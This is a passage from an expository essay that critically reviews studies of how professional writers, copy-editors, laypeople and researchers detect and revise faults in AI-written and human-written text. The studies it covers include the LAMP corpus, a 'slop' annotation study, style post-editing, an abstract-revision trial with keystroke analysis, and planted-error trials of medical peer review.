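| Cliché | 17% | Local | A realization no longer settles "like a heavy blanket" |
| Purple prose | Part of the remaining 17% | Local | An ornate account of a mother's sobs now begins "She cried" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Part of the remaining 17% | Local, but may point to a global problem | Instead of "whispered concerns" about a doctor, the text lists the injuries he treats |
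| Tense inconsistency | Part of the remaining 17% | Surface | Snowflakes that "began to drift" now "drifted" |

No category covers the argument, the order of ideas or the fit to the audience. Exposition and lack of specificity come closest, since too much explanation may be a sign of misjudging what readers can work out for themselves, and too little detail a sign of having nothing particular to say. Edits for word choice and cliché became rarer as the writers' ratings of the paragraphs rose, but edits for exposition and lack of specificity stayed about as common, so better wording apparently did not come with more substance.

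Replacements made up 74 percent of the edits, deletions 18 percent and insertions 8 percent. By this count, professionals editing AI paragraphs revised like Sommers's students, who also mostly substituted and deleted. The method explains some of the resemblance, because the researchers counted most edits as replacements unless the length changed by at least 40 characters, and the editing tool had the writers rewrite each passage in place.

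Software that compares meanings classed about 30 percent of the edits other than deletions as changing the meaning, although the researchers admit that the dividing line is fuzzy. In one paragraph, the model had written of "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The writer made the unsaid words specific by deciding that the character had not told the others that her boyfriend was black. The fault lies in one vague phrase, but in a complete story this repair would affect everything that followed.

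### Three writers and one paragraph

Three of the writers independently edited the same 50 paragraphs. Writer A averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, and writers B and C each averaged about six. In one of these paragraphs, the narrator worries about an unexplained change in weight and leaves an appointment with a slip for blood tests.

| Passage | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" | Cliché: "The numbers stared back" | Cliché: the numbers are now "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height" | Unnecessary exposition: deleted |
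| "an unsettling sense of mystery that gnawed at me" | Purple prose: deleted | Cliché, as part of a longer passage: the woman now whispers to a colleague, and the narrator realises that she is holding something back | No edit |

All three writers objected to the riddle, and two objected to the unsettling mystery. In the second passage, B turned a vague feeling into an event and gave the woman a secret that she didn't have in the draft.

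The researchers measured agreement on passages by precision, the share of one writer's highlighted text that another writer also highlighted. It averaged 0.57 for these three writers, and 0.23 when a match also required the same category. So where two writers had marked the same words, they chose the same category roughly 40 percent of the time. Random choices, made in the proportions found in the corpus, would have matched about 20 percent of the time. The writers evidently agreed to some extent about what was wrong, but not strongly.

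### What a single paragraph leaves out

The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and none belonged to a longer text, so there was little room for global problems. A paragraph can wander off its subject, but it has no earlier pages to repeat and no separate conclusion to contradict. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that editing by the paragraph may miss broader problems of structure and theme. They chose paragraphs partly to limit costs and writer fatigue.

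The categories further narrowed what the writers looked for. The writers learned all seven from examples before they started, so they knew to look for clichés, purple prose, awkward words and so on. They could also choose "Other", but did so for only 10 of the 8,035 edits, and they told the researchers that the list covered everything they had come across. This is good evidence that the categories suit short literary paragraphs, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI system can organise a report or keep an argument consistent.

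The corpus has no edits of human paragraphs for comparison either. Several writers said AI text needed more changes than human writing. One of them, who edits prose for a magazine, was struck by the clichés and the "direct exposition of intended meanings". But the writers knew they were editing AI text, and the researchers were paying them to improve it. Vocabulary is firmer evidence of a difference, since phrases such as "weight of" and "mix of" were common in the AI paragraphs but rare or absent in the human paragraphs the instructions were based on.

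### Finding the passage and repairing it

Writers generally thought that other writers' edits improved the paragraphs. Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs (the original, one edited by a writer, and one edited by a model) without knowing which was which. No one ranked a paragraph they had edited. They put the writer's version first 65 percent of the time and the original last 60 percent.

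In half of the paragraphs, the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked, and in the other half it rewrote passages it found itself. Its versions had an average rank of 1.99 in both cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that rewriting, rather than detection, limits automatic editing. The models sometimes replaced one cliché with another, and they tended to add decoration when a passage lacked detail.

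This conclusion may be too strong. The models' marks overlapped with the writers' almost as much as the writers' marks did with each other (the best precision was 0.46, against 0.57), so the two kinds of edited paragraph may have been similar. Finding the fault could matter much more in a long report, where it might be a missing section.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the same researchers (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used edits from a larger corpus of 1,282 paragraphs to train a model that scores writing quality. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each of 100 AI drafts. They preferred the highest-scoring edit (average rank 1.58) to a randomly chosen edit (2.09) and the first draft (2.26). But these drafts still came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

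The newer models in this study, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were scored only by the scoring model. With a prompt of about 30 words, the AI systems' median scores were between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for award-winning authors. When a prompt of 150 to 200 words supplied most of the content, the newer models reached about 7.0, while MFA students who wrote from the same details scored 8.6.

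The higher scores with detailed prompts suggest that some weak prose comes from having nothing to say, which a reviser can't fix one phrase at a time. But the scores may reflect signs of human authorship as well as quality, because when training the scoring model, the researchers gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every published paragraph by an MFA student a 7.5. No writer marked up the newer drafts, so we can't tell from the study which kinds of fault remained in them.

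Further training may remove many of the faults that the LAMP writers found. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared language models with MFA-trained writers and found the preference stated in its title. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) asked 28 writers and several models to imitate an author's style, and reported that models with extra training on high-quality books wrote at an expert level. But a preference for one whole excerpt over another doesn't show where a reviser would still want to change the preferred one.

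### Copy-editors and "slop"

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people call a text "slop", the popular term for low-quality AI output. They asked 19 people from fields including writing, linguistics, philosophy and computing to define the word and list its signs. They used the answers to draw up seven codes in three groups, covering the usefulness of the information, its quality, and the style.

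Five professional copy-editors tried out the codes on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries, then met to compare their marks. They had disagreed mostly about terminology and how much to mark, and less about which passages were bad. Three of them, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, went on to the main study. All three annotated the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure their agreement. The articles came from a collection that pairs human-written news stories with AI versions.

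The editors read each text to the end and decided whether it was slop before marking any passages. The articles averaged 871 words, long enough to have faults beyond the level of the sentence. All three editors marked a passage about surgery in the Roman Empire and the Renaissance as irrelevant. Nothing is wrong with its sentences, so an editor can object to it only by considering the article's purpose.

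On the articles, the precision for the three pairs of editors was 0.80, 0.64 and 0.67. These figures suggest fairly good agreement about which passages were bad, but they probably overstate it, because the calculation counts a text that neither editor marked as perfect agreement. If two editors both left the same six paragraphs out of ten unmarked, and their marks in the other four overlapped by half, their average precision would be 0.80, although they agreed on only half of what they marked.

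The three editors also marked different numbers of passages, averaging 12.6, 5.9 and 3.7 per article. When one editor marks many passages, another editor's few marks are likely to overlap with them, even if the two had different reasons.

The editors agreed much less about whether a text as a whole was slop. Shaib and colleagues measured this with AC1, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16 for the three pairs, and 0.12, 0.42 and 0.28 on the news articles alone. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be called slop, so the editors' overall verdicts were related to the faults they found, but the editors apparently had different thresholds. Three AI models given the same guide had a higher threshold than the editors, calling between 3 and 8 percent of the texts slop, compared with about a third for the editors.

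The table shows the editors' agreement on whether each code applied anywhere in a text. It does not measure whether they applied the code to the same passage.

| Code | What it covers | Share of texts with the code | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words with little information | 49% | 0.55 |
| Relevance | Content that doesn't serve the question or purpose | 69% | 0.24 |
| Factuality | False or misleading claims | 31% | 0.75 |
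| Bias | A one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one | 33% | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 75% | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation or an inconsistent argument | 51% | 0.51 |
| Tone | Wordy, unnatural or unsuitable language | 71% | 0.24 |

The three most common codes have the lowest agreement and the two rarest have the highest. Editors who seldom use a code will agree about most texts simply because neither of them used it. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that gives less credit for this kind of agreement, is between 0.01 and 0.18 for every code. The higher agreement on factual errors therefore doesn't show that editors recognise them more consistently than problems of tone. It is also unknown how many false claims all three editors missed, which researchers could count in a test with known errors of content.

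### Different diagnoses or vague labels?

Both groups of professionals agreed more on where the problems were than on what to call them. They may have detected the same problems but diagnosed them differently, as when two readers are uneasy about the same sentence but give different reasons.

The labels could produce the same result even if the editors' diagnoses were identical. In the slop guide, density covers text that is "verbose but conveys little actual information", while verbosity, which is part of tone, covers "excessive wordiness relative to the information conveyed". Two editors could both think a sentence uses thirty words for a ten-word idea and still choose codes from different groups. The LAMP categories overlap too, since a comparison can be both ornate and overused. LAMP's writers had to pick one category, so they had to leave out at least one correct description of such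 a comparison.

Allowing several labels doesn't solve the problem by itself. The slop editors could give a passage more than one code, but they were instructed to concentrate on the most significant issues. Two editors could therefore agree on everything that was wrong with a passage but disagree about which fault mattered most.

The edits are better evidence of diagnosis than the labels, because a diagnosis is supposed to point to a remedy. Writers A and C labeled the riddle differently but both removed the comparison, so they seem to have made the same diagnosis. A and B both called the riddle a cliché, but A seems to have thought that the sentence needed no image, and B that it needed a better one.

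Comparing the rewrites of all 50 shared paragraphs could show which case is more common, though imperfectly, because two people who see the same problem may prefer different fixes. The slop study can't be used for this comparison because its editors marked faults without fixing them.

On current evidence, vague categories probably explain a good part of the gap, though the LAMP figures don't rule out real differences in diagnosis. If two editors highlight the same sentence, the writer can be fairly confident that something is wrong with it, but should ask what they would change before acting on the label.

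### Making a draft sound like oneself

Professional editors usually judge a draft by general standards of good writing, but someone who asks an AI system for a wedding speech wants it to sound like the speaker. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can achieve this by post-editing, which means correcting or adapting a machine-generated draft.

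The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed the work of the 81 who finished the study and edited at least one draft. Each person chose six kinds of writing in which a personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology, and listed invented details for each. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into drafts of about 150 words each, and they spent at least two minutes editing each draft to sound like themselves.

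To measure style, the researchers used software that converts each text into a set of numbers, which tend to be similar for texts by the same author. They tested it on the texts that people had written alone. Given one of these, the software ranked the same person's other text first among 81 candidates 45 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. It therefore detects much of a person's style, but not all of it.

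Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate amount. Participants' ratings of how well the text matched their style rose by almost the same amount, 0.56. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to the participants' own (a difference of 1.43 standard deviations). They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to what the same person had written alone.

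The participants did not seem to notice this remaining distance. They rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written themselves as almost equally representative of their style, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. Their ratings of individual texts correlated weakly with the software's measurements, at 0.24.

The edits help explain how a draft could feel personal and still resemble AI writing. Participants changed "assistance" to "help" and "cozy" to "comfortable", removed dashes, and switched to British spelling. Baumler and colleagues reproduce a condolence note whose draft said a dog greeted everyone with a wiggle, "making each visit feel like a special occasion". The participant ended the sentence at the wiggle and began a new one with "She made each visit". Some participants removed flowery language, while others added clichés such as "She will forever be a part of our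 lives".

Two of the published examples show how much the amount of editing can vary. In an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant, the writer admitted to "causing a bit of a scene" and added "(wrongly)", and the edits amounted to about a third of the text. The software scored the result as much closer to the writer's own style. In a set of wedding vows, the edits amounted to less than a tenth. "My love" became "My soon to be husband" and "quick wit" became "love", but the result was no closer to the writer's style than the draft. Both writers kept every paragraph and idea in the model's order.

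The task gave participants little reason to change the structure or content of the drafts, because the texts were short, the content came from their own notes, and the researchers were interested in style. Even so, participants reported correcting the content of about 31 percent of the drafts. The researchers examined only about a fifth of the edited texts closely and left out near-complete rewrites, so they may have missed some people who abandoned the model's structure. Keystroke logs, which exist for researchers revising scientific abstracts, would show more of the process.

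Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the measurements and the ratings. The participants may have known only a few famous signs of AI writing, such as dashes and the word "delve", and failed to detect the rest. Or they may have seen nothing wrong with the remaining features the software measured, because these had no bearing on what they meant by their own style.

Other parts of the design may have widened the gap. The software had only two short samples of each person's writing, both written for different tasks than the edited drafts, so it may have underestimated how personal the edits were. The researchers also told participants that a bonus depended on keeping a consistent style throughout the study. Everyone received the bonus, but that requirement may have made people reluctant to say that an edited text didn't sound like them.

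After the study, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather post-edit a draft than write alone when personal style matters. They judged the edited drafts by their own sense of how they sound. No friend or future spouse read any of these texts, and someone who has known a participant for years might notice sooner than the participant that a draft doesn't sound like them.

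## Researchers revising AI-written and human-written abstracts

Unlike the LAMP corpus, the trial in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) includes edits to human drafts as well as AI ones. The researchers chose 45 computer science papers published in 2024 and had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each, in addition to the human-written one.

### Two abstracts for every paper

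GPT-4o extracted about 1,000 words from each paper, leaving out the abstract, then used the extract to write a new abstract of 150 to 200 words. The new abstract can be quite different from the human one. For a paper on 3D modelling, the human abstract begins "We present the Locally Adaptive Morphable Model". The AI abstract first explains why 3D shapes matter and what existing methods do badly, and introduces the new model only in its third sentence. Both orders are acceptable, and choosing between them requires considering the whole text.

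The researchers recruited 300 people with a background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and later excluded three whose responses were malformed. The other 297 each edited three abstracts, for a total of 891. The researchers call them authors, but "editors" is clearer because they were revising other people's work. The editors could read the extract next to the abstract, and the software blocked copying and pasting to make it harder to use an AI system.

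The trial randomized two things in a 2 by 2 design: whether an editor received human or AI abstracts, and whether the editor was told who had written them. Each editor earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen abstract from those they had edited. Editors revised each abstract only once and could not respond to the reviewers. The 159 reviewers, most of them graduate students, did not know where the abstracts came from.

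### How much the editors changed

Hazra and colleagues measured editing by edit distance, the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the first version into the last. Correcting "recieved" counts as two changes, and changing a deadline from "Friday" to "Monday" counts as three.

| Abstract | What editors learned about its source | Abstracts edited | Average edit distance | Share accepted |
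|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Nothing | 225 | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | A human wrote it | 219 | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | Nothing | 225 | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | An AI system wrote it | 222 | 211 | 77.3% |

The amount of editing varied so much that its standard deviation was larger than its average in every group. This suggests that a few editors rewrote most of an abstract while many changed very little.

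Editors who didn't know whether AI or a human had written each abstract changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and they edited less when they found an abstract readable. This is consistent with the worry that fluent prose makes a draft look finished. But the AI abstracts may also have had fewer faults, and the trial had no independent count of them.

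Editors with doctorates did the opposite, changing the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues think that experience in academic writing helps people recognise the oddities of AI prose, while less experienced editors mistake its fluency for quality. This is the trial's best evidence that experts notice more problems in AI text, because these editors saw no label identifying the source of the abstracts. However, the result comes from a subgroup, and a larger edit distance can reflect one long rewrite rather than many separate problems.

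Confidence in spotting AI text was a weaker predictor of how much people edited. Among people editing unlabelled AI abstracts, those who said they could often tell AI writing from human writing changed 257 characters on average, while the others changed 158. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for readability, confidence in the draft, gender and education.

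Telling editors the source reduced editing for both kinds of abstract, though only the reduction for human abstracts was statistically significant. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people defer to a human expert when they know one wrote the text. They also conclude that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when editors knew the source, but the averages don't support this. The average for AI abstracts fell from 245 to 211, and it was lower than the average for human abstracts with or without a label.

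### What acceptance measured

Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published original and used a 0-to-100 slider to rate how well the edited version did justice to the research. A score of 50 meant the two were equally good, and only a higher score counted as acceptance. An unedited human-written abstract should therefore fail, since it would be identical to the original. Because editors had to change something to succeed, it is hard to interpret the finding that more heavily edited abstracts were more likely to be accepted.

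The source of the abstract made no significant difference to acceptance. The largest gap was between AI abstracts whose editors knew the source (77.3 percent accepted) and those whose editors didn't (70.6 percent), and chance could plausibly explain it. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the amount of editing partly explains this gap. This is puzzling, because editors who knew the source made fewer changes. If knowing the source did help, it more likely affected which changes they made.

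Reviewers never judged the unedited GPT-4o abstracts, so the acceptance rate without editing could have been, for example, 30 percent or 70 percent. The trial shows that AI abstracts can reach about the same acceptance rate as human ones after modest changes, but not how much those changes contributed.

### From keystrokes to bursts

The edit distance compares only the first and last versions. To see what happened in between, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues analysed the keystroke logs from the same trial in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). They excluded 22 sessions in which they thought the editor had used AI, leaving 869 sessions and 236,033 edits.

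The researchers grouped the edits into 3,941 bursts because it is hard to tell from a single keystroke what someone is trying to do. A burst is a run of edits in one place that usually ends when the editor pauses for more than two seconds or moves to another part of the text. Software sorted the bursts into 16 types by features such as length, cursor movement and the mix of insertions and deletions, and the researchers then grouped these types into four families. The examples below are invented changes to the notice about seminar registration.

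| Family | Share of bursts | What the editor mainly does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 30% | Replaces material | "the usual forms" becomes "your registration form" |
| Expansion | 28% | Adds material | "in the department office" follows "on Thursday" |
| Pruning | 23% | Removes material | "As we all saw last autumn" disappears |
| Restructuring | 19% | Reworks a sentence or more with several kinds of edit | The last sentence becomes a polite request to register early |

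"Restructuring" mostly describes the size and mixture of the edits, although the name suggests global revision. Rewriting a sentence where it stands counts as restructuring by this definition. Moving a sentence to the top means deleting it in one place and adding it in another, and because changing places can end a burst, the log may record the move as pruning followed by expansion. Moving text was also more laborious than usual in this trial, because editors couldn't copy and paste and presumably had to retype it.

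### What the AI label did to expert editing

Education strongly affected how people responded to the label. The table shows Da Silva and colleagues' estimates for editors with at least a master's degree, who produced 37 percent of the data.

| Abstract | What editors learned about its source | Restructuring, share of bursts | Substitution, share of bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Nothing | 38.1% | 22.5% |
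| AI | An AI system wrote it | 22.0% | 41.3% |
| Human | Nothing | 25.1% | 35.6% |
| Human | A human wrote it | 36.2% | 18.0% |

When these editors knew that an AI system had written the abstract, restructuring bursts fell by 16.1 percentage points and substitution bursts rose by 18.8. Knowing that a human had written it had the opposite effect. Among editors with a bachelor's degree or less, knowing the source made no significant difference to either kind of burst, although those who knew the text was AI-written pruned less.

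Da Silva and colleagues attribute the change to a stigma against AI writing, which makes experts unwilling to revise it heavily. The label may instead have changed the editors' task definition. Editors who know that a machine wrote a text may look for words that sound machine-written and replace them. Or they may trust a language model to organize an abstract sensibly and concentrate on the wording. The logs are consistent with all three explanations.

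The label can hardly have changed anyone's skill, and the researchers assigned the labels at random, so the experts who knew the source should have been about as good at finding problems as those who didn't. Yet they revised very differently. A fall in restructuring is therefore poor evidence that editors could no longer see larger problems, since they may have stopped looking for them or decided not to fix them.

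Hazra and colleagues also interviewed six editors for 15 minutes each. One who knew that a human had written the abstract moved the new idea to the front, wanting the abstract to state what the paper proposed "right off the bat". Another, whose abstract was unlabelled, mostly adjusted grammar and tense. The researchers concluded from such answers that naming the source encourages people to reorganise. The logs support this for experts editing human abstracts but show the opposite for AI abstracts. With six people spread over four conditions, the interviews can illustrate how individual editors thought about the task but can't establish what was typical.

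One interviewee, who knew that an AI system had written the abstract, said it would be "more legible if restructured" into logically organised paragraphs. If the editor did not reorder the text, the keystroke data would not show that anyone had detected this global problem.

### Scoring an abstract by computer

To find out whether the edits improved the abstracts, Da Silva and colleagues used software to score each text on five properties. Each score combines several simple measurements, such as the number of words before the subject of a sentence. A score of 0 is typical of the unedited abstracts, and higher scores are supposed to mean better writing. The examples are invented.

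| Property | What raises the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Sentences that make clear who does what, with active verbs and people as subjects | "We tested the model" instead of "The model was tested" |
| Economy | Few filler words, long strings of nouns or actions turned into nouns | "We analysed the errors" instead of "We performed an analysis of the errors" |
| Structure | Subjects and verbs that come early and close together | "The model fails on long texts" instead of "The model, despite its speed and low cost, fails on long texts" |
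| Coherence | Neighbouring sentences that repeat words or share a subject, and new words that come late in a sentence | "We built a parser. The parser runs on a phone." |
| Framing | Clear signs of contrast, a problem stated with its consequences, and a well-placed main claim | "Existing tools are fast, but they miss rare errors, so users stop trusting them" |

"Structure" here means the grammar of a sentence, not the organisation of the abstract. Da Silva and colleagues treat coherence and framing as properties of the wider text, but two of their four coherence measurements compare adjacent sentences, and the other two concern the position of words within a sentence. Much of what they measure is therefore local by the definitions used for the earlier studies. An abstract could score well on coherence even if the result promised at the start differs from the one reported at the end.

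The researchers compared the two abstracts of each paper using a paired effect size. For each paper, they subtracted the human abstract's score from the AI abstract's. They then divided the average of the 45 differences by their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary across papers. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.45 means that the AI abstract scores higher for about two papers in three. A negative effect size means that the human abstracts score higher on average.

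| Property | Gap before editing (AI minus human) | Effect size before | Gap after editing | Effect size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Structure | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Coherence | −0.25 | −0.47 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| Economy | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| Framing | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Before editing, the AI abstracts had clearer and simpler sentences, and the human abstracts had better links between sentences. All three differences remained after editing, though those in structure and coherence shrank by about 30 percent. Da Silva and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that editors "fail to alter" the differences. In Hazra and colleagues' analysis, an AI detector still classified about four-fifths of the edited AI abstracts as AI-written.

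A tiny but consistent change can look important when judged by its effect size. Editing raised the economy of the AI abstracts by only 0.04, yet the effect size was 0.46, about the same as for the agency gap, a difference six times as large. In their statistics textbook, Navarro and Foxcroft advise readers who care about practical consequences to compare a difference with the spread of the original scores. The gain in economy looks very small by that comparison.

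The only other significant change was that the agency score of the AI abstracts fell from 0.10 to about 0. The editors may have made these sentences worse, or they may have been following a convention. The score rises with the use of "we" and falls with the passive, and many scientists learned to avoid "we" in formal writing. An editor who changes "We propose a model" to "This paper proposes a model" lowers the score by following a convention that reviewers may well share.

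Da Silva and colleagues also found that when editors used substitution, coherence scores rose by 0.48 in the quarter of passages with the lowest initial scores and fell by 0.33 in the highest quarter. Editors may have been good at finding weak spots, but almost any change would produce some of this pattern because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average, as they may have in Holliway's study. A fair test would compare the editors' changes with random rewording of the same passages.

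### Language models as editors

The researchers then gave all 90 abstracts to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, models from early 2026 that newer ones have since replaced. The first prompt contained the general advice on abstracts that the human editors had seen, and the second added a rubric describing the five properties and how the software measured them.

With the general advice, the models improved economy (an effect size of 0.31) and framing (0.22). With the rubric, they improved agency (0.50), economy (0.53) and structure (0.37), while the human editors' average effect on each property was close to zero. The comparison favours the models because only they were given the marking scheme.

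Neither prompt improved coherence, even though the rubric explained how to raise it. The models may be worse at judging links between sentences than at repairing individual sentences. Conciseness and coherence may also conflict, since cutting a repeated phrase shortens the text but removes overlap that counts toward the coherence score.

The models helped weak abstracts most. On average across the five properties, they raised the lower-scoring half from the 27th percentile to the 47th. In the higher-scoring half, they lowered coherence by 14 percentile points and framing by 12. As with the human editors, almost any rewriting would produce some of these gains and losses, but a researcher with a well-organised abstract has reason to check what a model has done to the order of its ideas and the links between them.

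In another test, the researchers picked 200 of the human bursts and asked the models to improve the same text. People had worked on a whole sentence or more in 37 percent of these bursts. The models did so in 86 percent when given the general advice, and in 53 percent when told to keep to the human editor's scope. Someone who wants help with one phrase may therefore have to reread several sentences to see what else changed.

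### Did editing make the AI abstracts more cohesive?

Hazra and colleagues report that edits to AI-written abstracts improved cohesion, the explicit links between sentences. Da Silva and colleagues, using nearly the same data, found no significant improvement in coherence. These results don't necessarily conflict, because cohesion and coherence are different properties.

The first rests on a single measurement of whether successive sentences keep the same topic. Hazra and colleagues found that the change in this measurement after editing was 0.051 higher for AI abstracts than for human ones. The AI abstracts may have improved by less than that, because the difference also depends on how editing changed the human abstracts. For example, if editing raised the measurement by 0.02 in AI abstracts and lowered it by 0.03 in human ones, the difference would be 0.05. Hazra and colleagues write that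 editing made unlabelled human abstracts slightly less cohesive.

Da Silva and colleagues combined topic continuity with other measurements into one score and compared the abstracts before and after editing. The score rose by 0.04 for AI abstracts, which chance could explain, and fell by 0.01 for human ones. The directions of these changes match the earlier finding. The gap between the AI abstracts and the higher-scoring human ones probably narrowed a little but did not close.

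The two analyses also used different units of comparison. Hazra and colleagues compared hundreds of edited abstracts, while Da Silva and colleagues compared 45 pairs, so each of the latter's post-editing scores presumably averages about ten people's versions. If one editor improved the links in an abstract and another damaged them, the average would barely change.

### Would readers agree with the coherence score?

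No reader judged the coherence of these abstracts, and computed links can be a poor substitute for such a judgment. Crossley and McNamara (2010), in *Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency*, had two experienced raters score 184 student essays. Coherence ratings correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.80). But most computed cohesion measures were either unrelated to the coherence ratings or lower in the essays that raters found more coherent. Word overlap between sentences, which resembles part of Da Silva and colleagues' score, was among the measures that were lower in those essays.

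The raters may not have needed the links, because a knowledgeable reader can work out how two sentences are connected and may find the repeated words tedious. The raters also agreed only moderately about coherence (a correlation of 0.37), so human judgments of coherence are an uncertain standard.

However, *Say more and be more coherent* (Crossley and McNamara, 2016) reported that experts rated essays as more coherent after deliberate improvements to their cohesion. A person improving an essay can add a link where readers would otherwise get lost, while software counts repetition anywhere. In the seminar notice, repeating "the adviser" instead of using "she" makes clear whose signature students need, but repeating "forms" in every sentence would raise the overlap without telling them anything new. Readers may therefore notice the coherence gap between AI and human abstracts, or the gap may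 appear only in the software's scores.

### How much the edits reveal about detection

Neither study planted problems or asked editors to mark what they noticed before changing it, so the edits are only indirect evidence of detection. In one published example, an editor replaced "circumvents" with "overcomes". The editor may have found "circumvents" pretentious, or may just have felt obliged to change something because they were being paid.

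A degree is also a rough proxy for skill in revising. People with doctorates have usually written a lot of research but may have had little practice finding faults in other people's drafts, and a professional editor may have only a bachelor's degree. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of experts was small. These editors also had about an hour for three papers that might lie well outside their specialty. They had to judge whether an abstract emphasized the wrong things by reading a thousand words of extracts, whereas the paper's own authors would already know.

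Abstracts, like the LAMP paragraphs, are too short to show many global problems. In longer texts, AI systems have more chances to organise an argument differently from people. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, compared the introductions of 76 linguistics articles with 608 that four newer models wrote for the same articles. They labelled what each passage did for the argument, such as reviewing earlier research or pointing out a gap. The human authors left out steps they didn't need, and more than a quarter omitted a whole stage of the argument. The models usually covered every stage and began their introductions in fewer ways.

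Scores for verbs and noun strings would not detect this difference, but a reader could. A student researcher read 120 of the introductions without knowing their source and classified 90 percent correctly. The student cited the argument's structure for 118 of them and the style for only 15. Because the student had received a guide to the stages and a summary of how the models tend to use them, the result shows what a reader can notice after learning what to look for. Recognising a model's habits is also easier than finding a fault, because an introduction that covers every stage in the usual order may be what its readers need.

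## Errors of fact and argument in fluent text: what human and AI reviewers catch

The trial by Hazra and colleagues can't show what its editors missed, because nobody had listed the faults in the abstracts they were given. Medical journals have run trials that measure this, using the same method as the 1986 study of the coach's letter. Researchers planted known errors in a research paper and counted how many were reported by each peer reviewer, who advises a journal on whether to publish the paper. The errors concerned the research itself, so a paper could contain all of them and still be well written.

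### Errors planted in medical papers

In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee, Christopher Martyn and a colleague took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted but not yet printed. They inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation and sent it to about 400 reviewers. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retells the results as a conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors and more identified one or two, but "quite a lot didn't detect any".

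Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look for more. The editors did not take up the offer. A reviewer who does this has judged the paper correctly but can score at most three out of eight. More broadly, Greenhalgh complains that the journal treated reviewing as spotting errors, when it is mainly interpretation and judgement.

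A later trial gives some idea of how much this early stopping matters. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, sent *BMJ* reviewers three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. All three papers reported randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, a subject chosen so that reviewers wouldn't need specialist medical knowledge.

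In a second article on the trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a randomised trial, chance should decide which patients receive the new treatment. If staff put the morning's patients in one group and the afternoon's in the other, for example, the groups may differ before the treatment starts. An error like this can take up a single sentence, but it undermines the paper's conclusion. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study, which presumably take some outside knowledge to spot.

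Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to recommend rejecting a paper. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, although they had less reason to stop. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection identified the biased randomisation, compared with under 40 percent of the others. Stopping early may therefore lower the scores of reviewers like Greenhalgh, but it does not explain well why reviewers who thought the paper could be published missed errors.

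### What training changed

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full day of training, another received a package to work through alone, and the third received no training. The table shows the average number of major errors each group found, out of nine.

| Group | Second paper, two to three months after training | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
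| Day of training | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

The trained reviewers found about one more error than the others on the second paper. The gap was smaller on the third paper, and it was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' scores on the first paper.

The reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed. The researchers suspect that some dropped out because they had not used the self-taught package. If so, the package looks a little more effective than it was.

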